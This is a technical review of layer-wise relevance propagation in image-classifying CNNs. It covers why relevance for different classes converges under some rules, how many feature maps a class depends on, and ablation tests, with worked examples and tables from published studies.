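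The theorem requires that the matrices have bounded size and converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when no lower unit receives relevance from both of the corresponding upper units. For example, if each unit passed all its relevance to a different unit below, the scores for different classes would remain different through any number of layers.

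The proof is geometric. Multiplying the product by another non-negative matrix replaces its columns with mixtures of the old ones. Each mixture lies between the columns it combines, so the widest angle between any two columns can't grow. Sixt and colleagues then show that, under their conditions, this angle must shrink to zero.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated it with random non-negative matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution as if it covered a single position. The columns became the same, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Fully connected layers satisfy the theorem's conditions. Real convolutions mix relevance across the image more slowly because each filter covers only a small patch.

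The theorem does not cover the αβ rule at α = 2 and β = 1, since some of its shares are negative. If each of two units had one input that raised it and one that lowered it, the shares could be:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix triples the difference between the classes at every layer, so negative shares can preserve that difference. Whether they do so in a trained network, where each unit has hundreds or thousands of inputs, is an empirical question.

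### Evidence from pixel maps

Most of the experiments propagate relevance back to the pixels. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied the z+ rule to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using a special rule only for the first layer. For each image, the heatmaps for the three most probable classes and ten randomly chosen others were almost identical. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

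Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs and the pooling layers. They argue that the same units are active whichever class one explains, so the same units receive relevance. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and I think they are right. The basic LRP rule also passes relevance only through the active units and the units that pooling selects, yet its heatmaps change with the class. Inactive units limit where relevance can go, but they don't determine how it divides among the active ones.

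Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. The rules that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one VGG-16 image, they explained both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" with the z+ rule and scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1. The differences over all the pixels added up to less than 0.0004.

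The αβ rule also converges in these networks at α = 2 and β = 1, the setting that Aketi and colleagues use for their matrix. With stronger negative weighting (α = 5 and β = 4), convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50, and the heatmaps became noisier.

Gibaru and Nyiri measured the same effect in November 2026. For each of 50 photographs, they explained VGG-16's two most probable classes, removed the signs and computed the rank correlation between the two pixel maps. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance. They also measured faithfulness by blurring patches of 200 other photographs in order of relevance. The faithfulness score is higher when the class score falls faster with the most relevant patches blurred first and more slowly with the least relevant blurred first.

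| Rule | Rank correlation between the top two classes | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| z+ | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1, and the remedy for missing negative inputs | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| Gradient × input | 0.76 | 0.053 |
| Random map | not measured | −0.001 |

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and in VGG-16 it is the same as the basic LRP rule. It was the only rule tested whose ranking of the pixels changed noticeably with the class. But it was also barely more faithful than a random map, so some of the change is probably noise, and 0.76 is not a good target for other rules. The top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and a good method should then give similar maps.

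The z+ rule's high faithfulness is compatible with its correlation of 1.00 because most of the photographs show one main object. A rule that always highlights this object will highlight the pixels that matter to the predicted class, even if it would highlight the same pixels for any other class.

### What may survive at the feature maps

A row of the relevance-score matrix comes from partway down the network, after fewer multiplications, so the pixel results can't show whether the row depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues also used a measure that tests this more directly, called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, passed both backward through the unchanged network and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer. In convolutional layers they did this separately for each position, across all the feature maps,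 which tests whether the mix of feature maps at each position depends on the relevance the backward pass started from.

By the end of the backward pass, every method except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares the activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

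Sixt and colleagues plot the values for the layers in between but don't give numbers. The curves rise as the backward pass moves away from its starting point, so the layers nearest the output keep the most information about the class. Even a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle still differ by 14 per cent of their length. This might be enough to change which maps rank highest.

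How much the scores depend on the explained class varies with the network. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer is followed only by an average over positions and one fully connected layer. Under the z+ rule, the relevance of a feature map in that last convolutional layer is proportional to its average activation times its positive weight for the explained class. Two classes with different weights will therefore get different rows, as in the small network. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer and mix relevance thoroughly.

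The rows can also differ when cosine similarity at each position shows no difference between classes. Suppose relevance is always split between two feature maps as 0.8 and 0.2 at one position, and as 0.3 and 0.7 at another. If nine-tenths of class A's relevance is at the first position and the rest is at the second, the two maps receive totals of 0.75 and 0.25. If these proportions are reversed for class B, the totals are 0.35 and 0.65. The matrix for such a network would still reflect the class, but only because the class determines how much relevance each position receives.

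### Randomised networks and their limits

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test of an explanation: replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and check whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't reflect what the upper layers learned. When Sixt and colleagues did this to VGG-16, the converging rules gave similar heatmaps even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

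Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against ranking methods by this test. Their first objection is that a method that produced random numbers would get an almost perfect score, because the structural similarity between two heatmaps is close to its minimum when they are statistically unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods pass.

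Their second objection is that a randomised network still has a lot in common with the original. The lower layers are unchanged, and a pixel that has no effect on them can't affect any output built on top of them. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upward with five different sets of weights. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish kept their relevance, while a lake surface and grass remained irrelevant. In ResNet-34, they randomised one late convolution and found that the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, because most of the signal bypassed that layer through a skip connection. A faithful explanation should change little in such a case.

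Part of this argument is that feature maps with large activations will probably contribute strongly to the output even if the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single unit. They consider two equally large groups of inputs, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, and the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The probability that the weaker group contributes more than a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 3 per cent. A strongly active feature map may therefore rank high for many classes because it contributes to many class scores, not because the rule ignores which class is being explained.

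Binder and colleagues also compared the results with an occlusion test on three other networks. They blurred the most relevant regions of an image and measured how far the output fell. Several LRP rules did clearly better than gradient methods, although they had done worse in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all.

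These objections weaken the evidence from randomised weights much more than the evidence from changing the class. Gibaru and Nyiri left the network intact and changed only the starting class, and Sixt and colleagues changed only the relevance in their cosine test. The matrix argument doesn't depend on random weights either. The objection about noise does apply to the random-class comparison, where a noisy method would also seem sensitive to the class. Some similarity between classes is expected because they share the lower layers, but a rank correlation of 1.00 for two classes means that the choice between them had almost no effect on the order of the pixels.

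### Changing the rule near the output

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box around the explained object. They tested the usual mixture of rules, which applies the αβ rule only in the convolutional layers, on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC and 50,000 from ImageNet. Pascal VOC images often contain objects of several classes, while each ImageNet image has one labelled class.

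| Rule | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| z+ throughout | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Basic rule throughout | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Basic or ε rule, then z+ | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Basic or ε rule, then αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On ImageNet, the mixed rules have no advantage in this average, but on Pascal VOC, where highlighting the wrong object is a real possibility, they do clearly better than either αβ setting used throughout. For objects covering no more than a quarter of a Pascal VOC image, mixing the basic rule with z+ nearly doubled the share, from 0.16 to 0.31. On ImageNet, the same change raised it only from 0.31 to 0.35. The ImageNet and Pascal VOC results also come from different networks, but the pattern is what one would expect if the mixed rules helped mainly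 by being more sensitive to the class.

These results concern pixels, where Sixt and colleagues found that the mixture only partly solves the problem. In VGG-16, the relevance vectors stay distinct through the fully connected layers and begin to converge once the αβ rule applies. Changing the class can then strengthen or weaken whole regions, but it can't bring out different details within them. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence over the whole image.

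By the same finding, a matrix for VGG-16's last convolutional layer should keep much more class information with the mixed rules than with the αβ rule throughout. With the mixed rules, the backward pass reaches this layer's feature maps through the fully connected layers alone, before the αβ rule can remove class information. The advantage should shrink in layers closer to the input.

### Subtracting the other classes

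Another approach, contrastive LRP, changes the starting vector. Gu and colleagues subtract an explanation of the other classes from the explanation of the chosen class, then set negative pixel values to zero. They tried two ways of representing the other classes. One spreads the chosen class's score evenly over all the others. The other reverses the signs of the weights leading to the chosen class, so evidence against the class becomes evidence for its opposite.

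Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that an even penalty treats an absent class like one that is plainly in the picture. They start from the gradient of the chosen class's softmax probability instead. If *z<sub>t</sub>* and *p<sub>t</sub>* are the score and probability of the explained class *t*, and there are *N* classes, the starting values are:

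| Method | Explained class *t* | Another class *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | *z<sub>t</sub>* | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP, even version | *z<sub>t</sub>* | −*z<sub>t</sub>* / (*N* − 1) |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | *p<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) | −*p<sub>t</sub>p<sub>n</sub>* |

Suppose a network gives cat a probability of 0.70, dog 0.25 and truck 0.05. The even version subtracts the same amount for dog and truck. Softmax-gradient LRP starts with 0.21 for cat, −0.175 for dog and −0.035 for truck, so it subtracts five times as much for dog as for truck. The starting values add up to zero in both methods.

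Gu and colleagues tested their method by covering a 9 by 9 patch around the most relevant pixel and measuring how far the output for the correct class fell. In AlexNet, the drop rose from 0.162 with ordinary LRP to 0.209 with the even version. In VGG-16 it rose only from 0.371 to 0.384, and reversing the weights gave 0.391. The gains are modest, but the test used the correct class, which is usually the most prominent object, so it was poorly suited to detecting class sensitivity.

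In a better test, Iwana and colleagues explained VGG-16's second most probable class. Covering the patch that ordinary LRP ranked highest raised the probability of this class, presumably because the patch lay on the object of the most probable class. Covering the patch ranked highest by softmax-gradient LRP caused the largest drop in probability at every patch size they tried, from 1 to 9 pixels wide. This method did worse when the object was a small part of the picture, such as chocolate sauce on a plate of food, because the subtraction for other objects could outweigh the object's own relevance.

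Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction leaves the underlying convergence in place. For a fixed image, the LRP rules are linear in the starting vector, so a contrastive map is the difference between ordinary maps. In the two-unit example, subtracting the explanations after three layers gives 0.008 and −0.008, which have the right signs but are tiny. Subtraction makes small differences visible by removing the large part that the classes share, but it can't recover anything that the backward pass has lost. The tests by Iwana and colleagues suggest that, in VGG-16, what remains is often useful.

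Both methods produced pixel maps, but stopping the backward pass early would give the relevance of the feature maps, which could then be averaged. In the three-map network, an even subtraction on the cat images gives a cat row of (1.59, −0.09, −1.5). The subtraction serves the same purpose as centring but uses a single set of photographs.

Softmax-gradient LRP would need an adjustment before averaging. An image with a class probability *p<sub>t</sub>* of 0.5 starts with a relevance of 0.25 for that class, while one with a probability of 0.99 starts with only 0.0099. A plain average would therefore give the uncertain image about 25 times as much weight. Dividing each image's relevance by *p<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) would fix this.

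### Class sensitivity in early layers

In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues report that feature maps in the early layers of ResNet-50 show clear signs of the class. They should show little sign of it if relevance converges as it moves down. The method runs LRP with the even contrastive start, stops at a chosen layer and adds up each feature map's relevance over its positions. The heatmap is the sum of the activation maps weighted by these totals.

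These heatmaps are evidence about feature maps, even though they look like pixel maps. An image produces the same activations whichever class is being explained, so two heatmaps of it can differ only because of the weights on the feature maps. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for the two classes separated the animals at every depth, including the first of ResNet-50's four groups of layers. The relevance of individual feature maps must therefore have depended on the class.

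Lee and colleagues conclude that shallow layers extract class-specific information. But a layer could pass this test without containing anything like a zebra detector, because one map that responds to stripes and another that responds to grey, wrinkled texture would be enough to separate the animals in that photograph. Another of their examples supports this interpretation. For a magpie sitting on a bar, the heatmaps from the two deepest groups showed only the bird, while those from the first group showed both the bird and the bar.

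The evidence for class sensitivity consists of example images. Lee and colleagues also took 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, kept the half of each image that the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the average percentage drop in the probability of the correct class. This measurement does not test class sensitivity. Grad-CAM, in the table, is a similar method that weights the feature maps by their gradients.

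| Network and layer | Relevance-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second group | 39.0 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50, last group | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| VGG-16, third pooling layer | 72.3 | 85.4 |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 22.4 | 23.2 |

Smaller drops are better, so relevance was a much better weight than the gradient in the middle layers of ResNet-50. In VGG-16 the advantage was smaller, and both methods produced poor heatmaps in the early layers. Relevance-CAM's heatmaps for ResNet-50 also overlapped well with the boxes around objects, even in the first group of layers, where the overlap was 0.30, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM. But these tests only used heatmaps for the correct class, and a method that always found the main object would do well on them.

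The contrastive start also makes it hard to apply these findings to the matrix of Aketi and colleagues, which does not subtract other classes. Once the shared relevance is subtracted, a small difference between two classes can dominate a heatmap, even if it hardly affects the order of the maps in a row computed without subtraction. Neither these experiments nor the pixel tests averaged feature-map relevance by class, so the size of the class effect in such a matrix remains unmeasured. Measuring it for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 would take little compute, because after one forward pass per image, each additional class needs a backward pass through only the pooling layer and three fully connected layers.

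## What the averages show about localised and distributed representations

The rows and columns of the relevance-score matrix need separate measures, because how many feature maps a class depends on is a different question from how many classes depend on a given feature map.

### Counting along a row and down a column

To measure a row, set its negative entries to zero and divide the rest by their total. This gives each feature map *f* a share *p<sub>f</sub>* of the positive relevance. The half count is the smallest number of maps whose shares add up to at least half. The effective number of maps is:

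$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_f p_f^2}$$

If *n* maps have equal shares, the effective number is *n*. Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an effective number of 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 2.67, which is less than 3 because one map has a larger share than the others. The half count for these shares is 1.

The half count depends only on the leading maps. Suppose one map supplies half of a score and fifty others supply 1 per cent each. The half count is then 1, the effective number is 3.9, and reaching 90 per cent takes 41 maps. Published counts use different thresholds, so they are hard to compare directly.

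The same formula gives the breadth of a column, with each class's share of the map's positive relevance in place of *p<sub>f</sub>*. In the small network with the classes cat, dog and truck, map 1 has a relevance of 1.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, so its breadth is an effective 1.54 classes. Map 3 has positive relevance only for truck, so its breadth is 1. Breadth does not measure importance, since a map with the same tiny positive relevance for every ImageNet class would have a breadth of 1,000, so it helps to look at the column's total as well.

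A concentrated row is not enough to show that a class is localised. Suppose a layer has four maps and every class has the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each class then has an effective number of 1.9 maps, but all of them depend on the same map. If four classes each had their 0.7 on a different map, the rows would be just as concentrated, but their average would have an effective number of 4. It is therefore useful to compute the effective number for the average row. If it is as low as for the individual rows, the concentration is a property of the layer rather than of any particular class.

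These counts should use uncentred relevance, because centring makes each class look more localised than it is. The cat row, for example, has two positive entries before centring and one after.

### How many feature maps a photograph uses

Achtibat and colleagues measured concentration in VGG-16 on 250 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they ranked the feature maps of a layer by relevance. They then switched the maps off one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far the network's confidence in the class fell. For this second part they used only photographs to which the network gave a probability above 50 per cent. These are the averages for the last convolutional layer, which has 512 maps:

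| Percentage | Maps that hold this much of the relevance | Maps to switch off for confidence to fall by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 58 | 14 |
| 90 | 74 | 16 |
| 95 | 100 | 20 |

About 300 of the 512 maps played no part in a typical prediction. A small number also held most of the negative relevance.

Switching off 14 maps can have such a large effect because a class score is the evidence for the class minus the evidence against it. Suppose the positive contributions add up to 30 and the negative ones to −20, for a score of 10. Removing maps that supply a third of the positive evidence reduces the score to zero. The 14 maps are therefore important to the prediction, but they don't supply 85 per cent of the evidence.

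When the experimenters removed the least relevant maps first instead, confidence fell below 15 per cent of its original value only when they reached the last four. This order begins by removing the maps that count against the class, so by the end there is no evidence against the class for the last few maps to outweigh. The result therefore does not show that a handful of maps is enough.

Relevance was also concentrated in the first convolutional layer and spread more widely in the seventh. The first layer is an example of a concentrated row with broad columns, because one photograph may depend on a few edge and colour maps useful for almost any class. Confidence fell more slowly in these two layers than in the last one. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that classes share simple features more, and that these features can partly replace one another.

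The shares describe only how relevance divides within a layer, so they can mislead in networks with skip connections. In ResNet-34, one layer received about 52 per cent of the total relevance on average, while another received only 0.6 per cent because most of the signal bypassed it. The network kept over 80 per cent of its confidence when every map in the bypassed layer was switched off. A row for that layer could therefore be highly concentrated even though the layer matters little to the class decision.

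These are counts for single photographs, and the rows of a relevance-score matrix are usually less concentrated. Suppose half the photographs of a class depend on one map and the other half on a different one. The effective number of maps is then 1 for each photograph but 2 for the row. When every photograph has the same total relevance and none of it is negative, averaging can't increase the share held by the top maps. It leaves that share unchanged only if the top maps are the same for every photograph. A typical class row in VGG-16's last convolutional layer would therefore probably need more than 58 maps to reach 85 per cent of its relevance.

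### The head and the body of an animal

In 63 photographs of cats and 137 of dogs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that a median of 24 maps accounted for half of the relevance from the animal's head. They multiplied each map's relevance by the fraction of it that reached the pixels of the head. If a map had a relevance of 0.10 and 70 per cent of it went to the head, 0.07 counted as evidence from the head. They did the same for the body and the background.

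They used two rules. One was z+. The other also divides relevance between positive and negative contributions, but gives more weight to the positive ones at the more active units. The medians were:

| | z+ | Activity-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maps that carry half of the head's evidence, last convolutional layer | 24 | 31 |
| The same, last layer of the fourth block | 65 | 87 |
| Maps in the top ten for both head and body | 3 | 2 |

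Both layers have 512 maps, so the head's evidence is more concentrated in the later one. Under z+, the head supplied 42 per cent of the class score, the body 22, the background 18 and the biases 17. The half of the head's evidence that comes from 24 maps is therefore only about a fifth of the score.

The head and the body depend on largely different maps, and the ten leading maps for the head drew 76 per cent of their evidence from the head itself. Evidence for the whole animal is probably spread over more maps than evidence for its head. A class like "cat" might look distributed because it combines several fairly localised parts. The choice of images makes this result somewhat more likely, because Gibaru and Nyiri left out close-ups that showed little of the body. They also point out that these counts show how a rule divides the score and do not test the maps' causal role.

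### How many filters a class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, approached the row question without relevance. They took the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, which has 256 filters, and reduced each feature map to its highest value. This loses little information about the class. In a related test on whole images, it lowered average precision from 65.6 to 62.5 per cent. (Average precision is 100 per cent when every example of a class ranks above every other image.)

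They then trained a separate linear classifier to recognise each of the 20 object classes in Pascal VOC 2007. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights in this classifier, trained new classifiers on only the top few, and recorded how many filters it took to reach a given percentage of the full performance. The results for ten of the classes, before any further training of the network on Pascal VOC, were:

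| Class | Filters for 50 per cent | Filters for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Television | 2 | 25 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of filters needed was 10 for half the performance and 40 for nine-tenths. How localised a class looks therefore depends heavily on the threshold. "Cat" looks highly localised at the first threshold but needs 20 filters at the second, where "cow" needs 100 of the 256. "Person" also looks more localised than it is, because people are the most common objects in the dataset. A random filter has an average precision equal to the class's share of the examples, so a common class starts closer to half the full performance.

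In the same experiments, Agrawal and colleagues searched for "grandmother cells", filters that respond strongly to every member of one class and to nothing else. They object to the usual evidence for a cat filter, that the ten images that activate it most are all cats, because this doesn't show how it responds to other cats. A real cat filter's response alone would separate cats from other objects with high average precision. They found filters that came near this standard for only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat. For most classes, even the best filters also responded strongly to many other objects.

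This is good evidence that most classes are spread over many filters in that layer. But a newly trained classifier shows only what information the filters contain, and the original network might not use it the same way. The relevance-score matrix is closer to how the original network computes the class score, although its values depend on a propagation rule.

### Sharing between classes

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most important filters for each pair of classes. Two sets of 50 drawn at random from the 256 filters would share 19.5 per cent on average. Most pairs of classes overlapped little, though related classes shared more. The researchers take the low overlap as further evidence of a distributed representation. I think it suggests the opposite, because separate sets of filters mean that each filter is important to few classes. Their other results support "distributed"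 in the sense that each class depends on many filters, but not in the sense that each filter matters to many classes.

The method also limits how small the overlap can be. Twenty lists of 50 contain 1,000 entries, so each of the 256 filters appears on an average of 3.9 lists, whatever the network has learned. Even with the entries spread as evenly as possible, two classes would share about 15 per cent of their filters on average, not far below the 19.5 per cent expected by chance. Any analysis that keeps a fixed number of maps per class has this problem. Aketi and colleagues chose 64 maps per class for CIFAR-10, so each map in a layer of 512 appears on 1.25 lists on average.

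Comparing whole rows avoids the cutoff. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, did this for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They computed relevance with the ε rule and summarised each class's photographs by a "prototype", the centre of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to their relevance scores. With one prototype per class, the prototype is the class average and so corresponds to a row of the relevance-score matrix. Among the first 20 ImageNet classes, the fish classes had rows similar to one another, as did the bird classes.

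The rows for brambling and robin had a cosine similarity of 0.80. Both classes depend on maps for orange-brown colour, but a grey-and-white spotted texture indicates the brambling, and a combination of brown, white and black patches indicates the robin. Such differences are compatible with a similarity of 0.80, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 63 per cent of their length. Some of the similarity may come from the photographs rather than from how the network uses its maps.

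*CHIP* (2019) also found that only a small subset of maps in the last convolutional layer is important to each class, and that the size of this subset varies between classes. These subsets can still overlap for classes that share a colour or texture but little else. Achtibat and colleagues list the classes to which individual VGG-16 maps contribute most on average. The top three for map 457, which responds to red, are strawberry, ambulance and hen. For map 209, which responds to regular dots, they are thimble, limpkin (a wading bird) and chain mail.

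Column breadth also depends on how finely the dataset divides its classes. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, so a map that supported all of them equally, and no other classes, would have a breadth of 120. In CIFAR-10, where "dog" is a single class, the same map would have a breadth of 1. Adding up the relevance of closely related classes before computing the breadth would make datasets easier to compare.

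### Whether early layers are class-specific

Aketi and colleagues did not attach their error detectors to the first layers of a network, partly because the feature maps there "are not class specific". They do not report measuring this directly, but other studies support it.

Agrawal and colleagues collected each filter's responses above a threshold, counted how many came from each class and computed the entropy of these counts. The entropy is 4.3 bits if the responses come equally from all 20 classes and zero if they all come from one. Averaged over many thresholds, the entropy fell from the first layer to the seventh, so the later filters were more selective. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found no class-selective neurons in the shallow layers of its network. About 5 per cent of neurons in the third convolutional layer were quite selective, and most of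 the selective neurons were in deeper layers. *An Information-theoretic Visual Analysis Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that, in a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, lower-layer filters behaved more consistently across the classes than higher-layer ones.

*DRNet* (2019) selects the channels a network needs for a smaller task and runs only those. To tell planes from trucks, VGG-16 needed more of its channels in the early layers than in the later ones. This is consistent with early features being useful for most classes, but a test with two classes can't show how many others need the same channels.

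Most of this evidence is about activation, but relevance can differ between classes even when activation does not, as in Lee and colleagues' heatmaps of a zebra and an elephant. "Not class-specific" should therefore mean that early maps contribute to many classes, possibly to different degrees.

A relevance-score matrix is poor evidence that a network uses the same early features for every class. If the backward pass loses information about which class is being explained, the early rows could look alike even when the network uses early features differently for each class. Sharing early features across classes is also not universal, since a CNN for DNA sequences has class-specific filters in its first layer.

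### How the propagation rule changes the count

Gibaru and Nyiri's two rules gave counts that differed by about a third on the same photographs. The difference can be much larger in principle. Suppose two feature maps feed two hidden units, A and B. Map 1 contributes 3 to each unit, and map 2 contributes 2 to A only. Unit A is then 5 and unit B is 3, and the class score, A − B, is 2.

| Rule | Share of map 1 | Share of map 2 | Effective number of maps |
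|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1, and the remedy for missing negative inputs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.47 |
| z+ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.92 |

Under the basic rule, map 1's support through A cancels its opposition through B, so the class looks perfectly localised in map 2. The z+ rule leaves out B and divides the relevance almost evenly between the two maps. The basic rule is right here, because switching off map 1 leaves the score at 2, while switching off map 2 brings it to zero. In a deep network, however, the basic rule is often too noisy to trust, so this example doesn't justify preferring it in general.

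Repeated steps of the z+ rule can also make the relevance shares more even. In the two-unit chain from the discussion of class sensitivity, three layers are enough to raise the effective number from 1 to almost 2. In a real network, this counteracts the tendency of relevance to concentrate in a few strongly active maps, so a count reflects both the network's representation and the rule's mixing.

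Dreyer and colleagues found that prototypes based on relevance are sparser than those based on activation, because features that are present but unused receive little relevance. A few maps can therefore account for most of the relevance for a class even when many more are active for it.

### Duplicated feature maps

Suppose one map supplies the whole score of a class, and we replace it with ten identical copies whose outgoing weights are each a tenth as large. The score stays the same, but the effective number of maps rises from 1 to 10. Each copy looks unimportant because switching it off lowers the score by only a tenth, even though the ten together supply all of it. Maps in trained networks are rarely exact copies, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever several maps respond to much the same pattern.

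One remedy is to group similar maps and add up their relevance before counting. Achtibat and colleagues use a measure of similarity that would serve for this. For each map *q*, they take the set *X<sub>q</sub>* of *k* images that represent it best, and compare its activations *z<sub>q</sub>* with those of another map *p* on these images:

$$\cos_{qp} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in X_q} \frac{z_q(x) \cdot z_p(x)}{\lVert z_q(x)\rVert\,\lVert z_p(x)\rVert}, \qquad \rho_{qp} = \frac{\cos_{qp} + \cos_{pq}}{2}$$

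Averaging the two directions is necessary because each map has its own set of images. After a ReLU, the result ranges from 0, for maps that never respond in the same places, to 1, for maps whose responses always have the same pattern.

However, grouping maps with similar activations can hide evidence. The button and key filters described earlier have similar activations, but some support "remote control" and others count against it, so adding up their relevance would cancel real evidence for and against the class. It is safer to merge maps only if their relevance also rises and falls together across images and explained classes.

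### Other axes than the feature maps

Counting feature maps assumes that they are the right units. A visual pattern might instead correspond to a combination of maps, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with one axis per map. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) add a virtual layer that rotates these axes and immediately rotates them back. The network's output stays the same, but relevance can be measured along the rotated axes.

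Let *a* be the list of activations and *R<sub>j</sub>* the relevance of map *j*. Chormai and colleagues define a second list, *c*, with entries *c<sub>j</sub>* = *R<sub>j</sub>*/*a<sub>j</sub>* for active maps and zero for the rest. Under the basic LRP rule, the relevance of a direction *u* of length 1 is:

$$R_u = (u^{\top} a)\,(u^{\top} c)$$

Suppose two maps each have an activation of 1 and a relevance of 0.5, so *a* = (1, 1) and *c* = (0.5, 0.5). The effective number of maps is 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one points along (1, 1), that axis has all the relevance and the effective number falls to 1. If instead only the first map is active and relevant, the same rotation divides its relevance equally between the two new axes, and the effective number rises from 1 to 2. The total relevance is 1 in every case, but the same prediction looks localised on one set of axes and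 distributed on the other.

Chormai and colleagues use this freedom to look for the few directions that hold the most relevance, a method they call principal relevant component analysis. If the columns of a matrix *U* are *d* directions at right angles to one another, the method solves:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^{\top} a)^{\top} (U^{\top} c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^{\top} U = I_d$$

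The *d* directions that hold the most average relevance are the *d* leading eigenvectors of the matrix E[*ac*<sup>⊤</sup> + *ca*<sup>⊤</sup>], where the average can be taken over the images of a single class. Ordinary principal component analysis instead finds the directions in which activations vary most, and these may have no effect on the class score. Each feature map is itself a possible direction in the relevance analysis, so the best *d* directions always hold at least as much average relevance as the best *d* maps. A class can therefore look more localised in these directions than in single maps, but never less.

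A related method divides the relevance among several groups of directions. For the class "basketball" in VGG-16, Chormai and colleagues extracted four such groups from the last layer of the fourth block. On an example photograph, the groups corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. These four groups may describe the prediction more usefully than a long list of feature maps, although the researchers chose the number four.

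The original axes matter, however, because ReLU acts on each feature map separately. Rotating the axes before a ReLU without rotating them back would generally change what the network computes. The number of maps that carry a class is therefore a real property of the network's structure, even if it differs from the number of visual patterns the network uses to recognise that class.

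## Testing the selected feature maps by removing or reusing them

A list of relevant feature maps depends on the propagation rule, but we can test it on the network itself. If a map drives the "cat" score, switching it off (ablation) should make the network worse at recognising cats. A drop in accuracy for cats is weak evidence by itself. It should be larger than the drop for other classes, because removing an edge detector would hurt every class, and larger than the drop from removing a random map in the same layer, because damage to almost any part of a network can reduce accuracy.

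### What a successful test looks like

In the small network with the classes cat, dog and truck, we can set one map at a time to zero and record how far the true class's score falls. The averages over each class's two images are:

| Map removed | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 7.5 |

A negative number means the score rises. Map 1 passes both comparisons for "cat" because removing it lowers the score for cat more than for dog or truck, and lowers the cat score more than removing map 2 or map 3 does. The results also agree with the relevance-score matrix, where map 1 has the highest relevance for cat, map 2 for dog and map 3 for truck.

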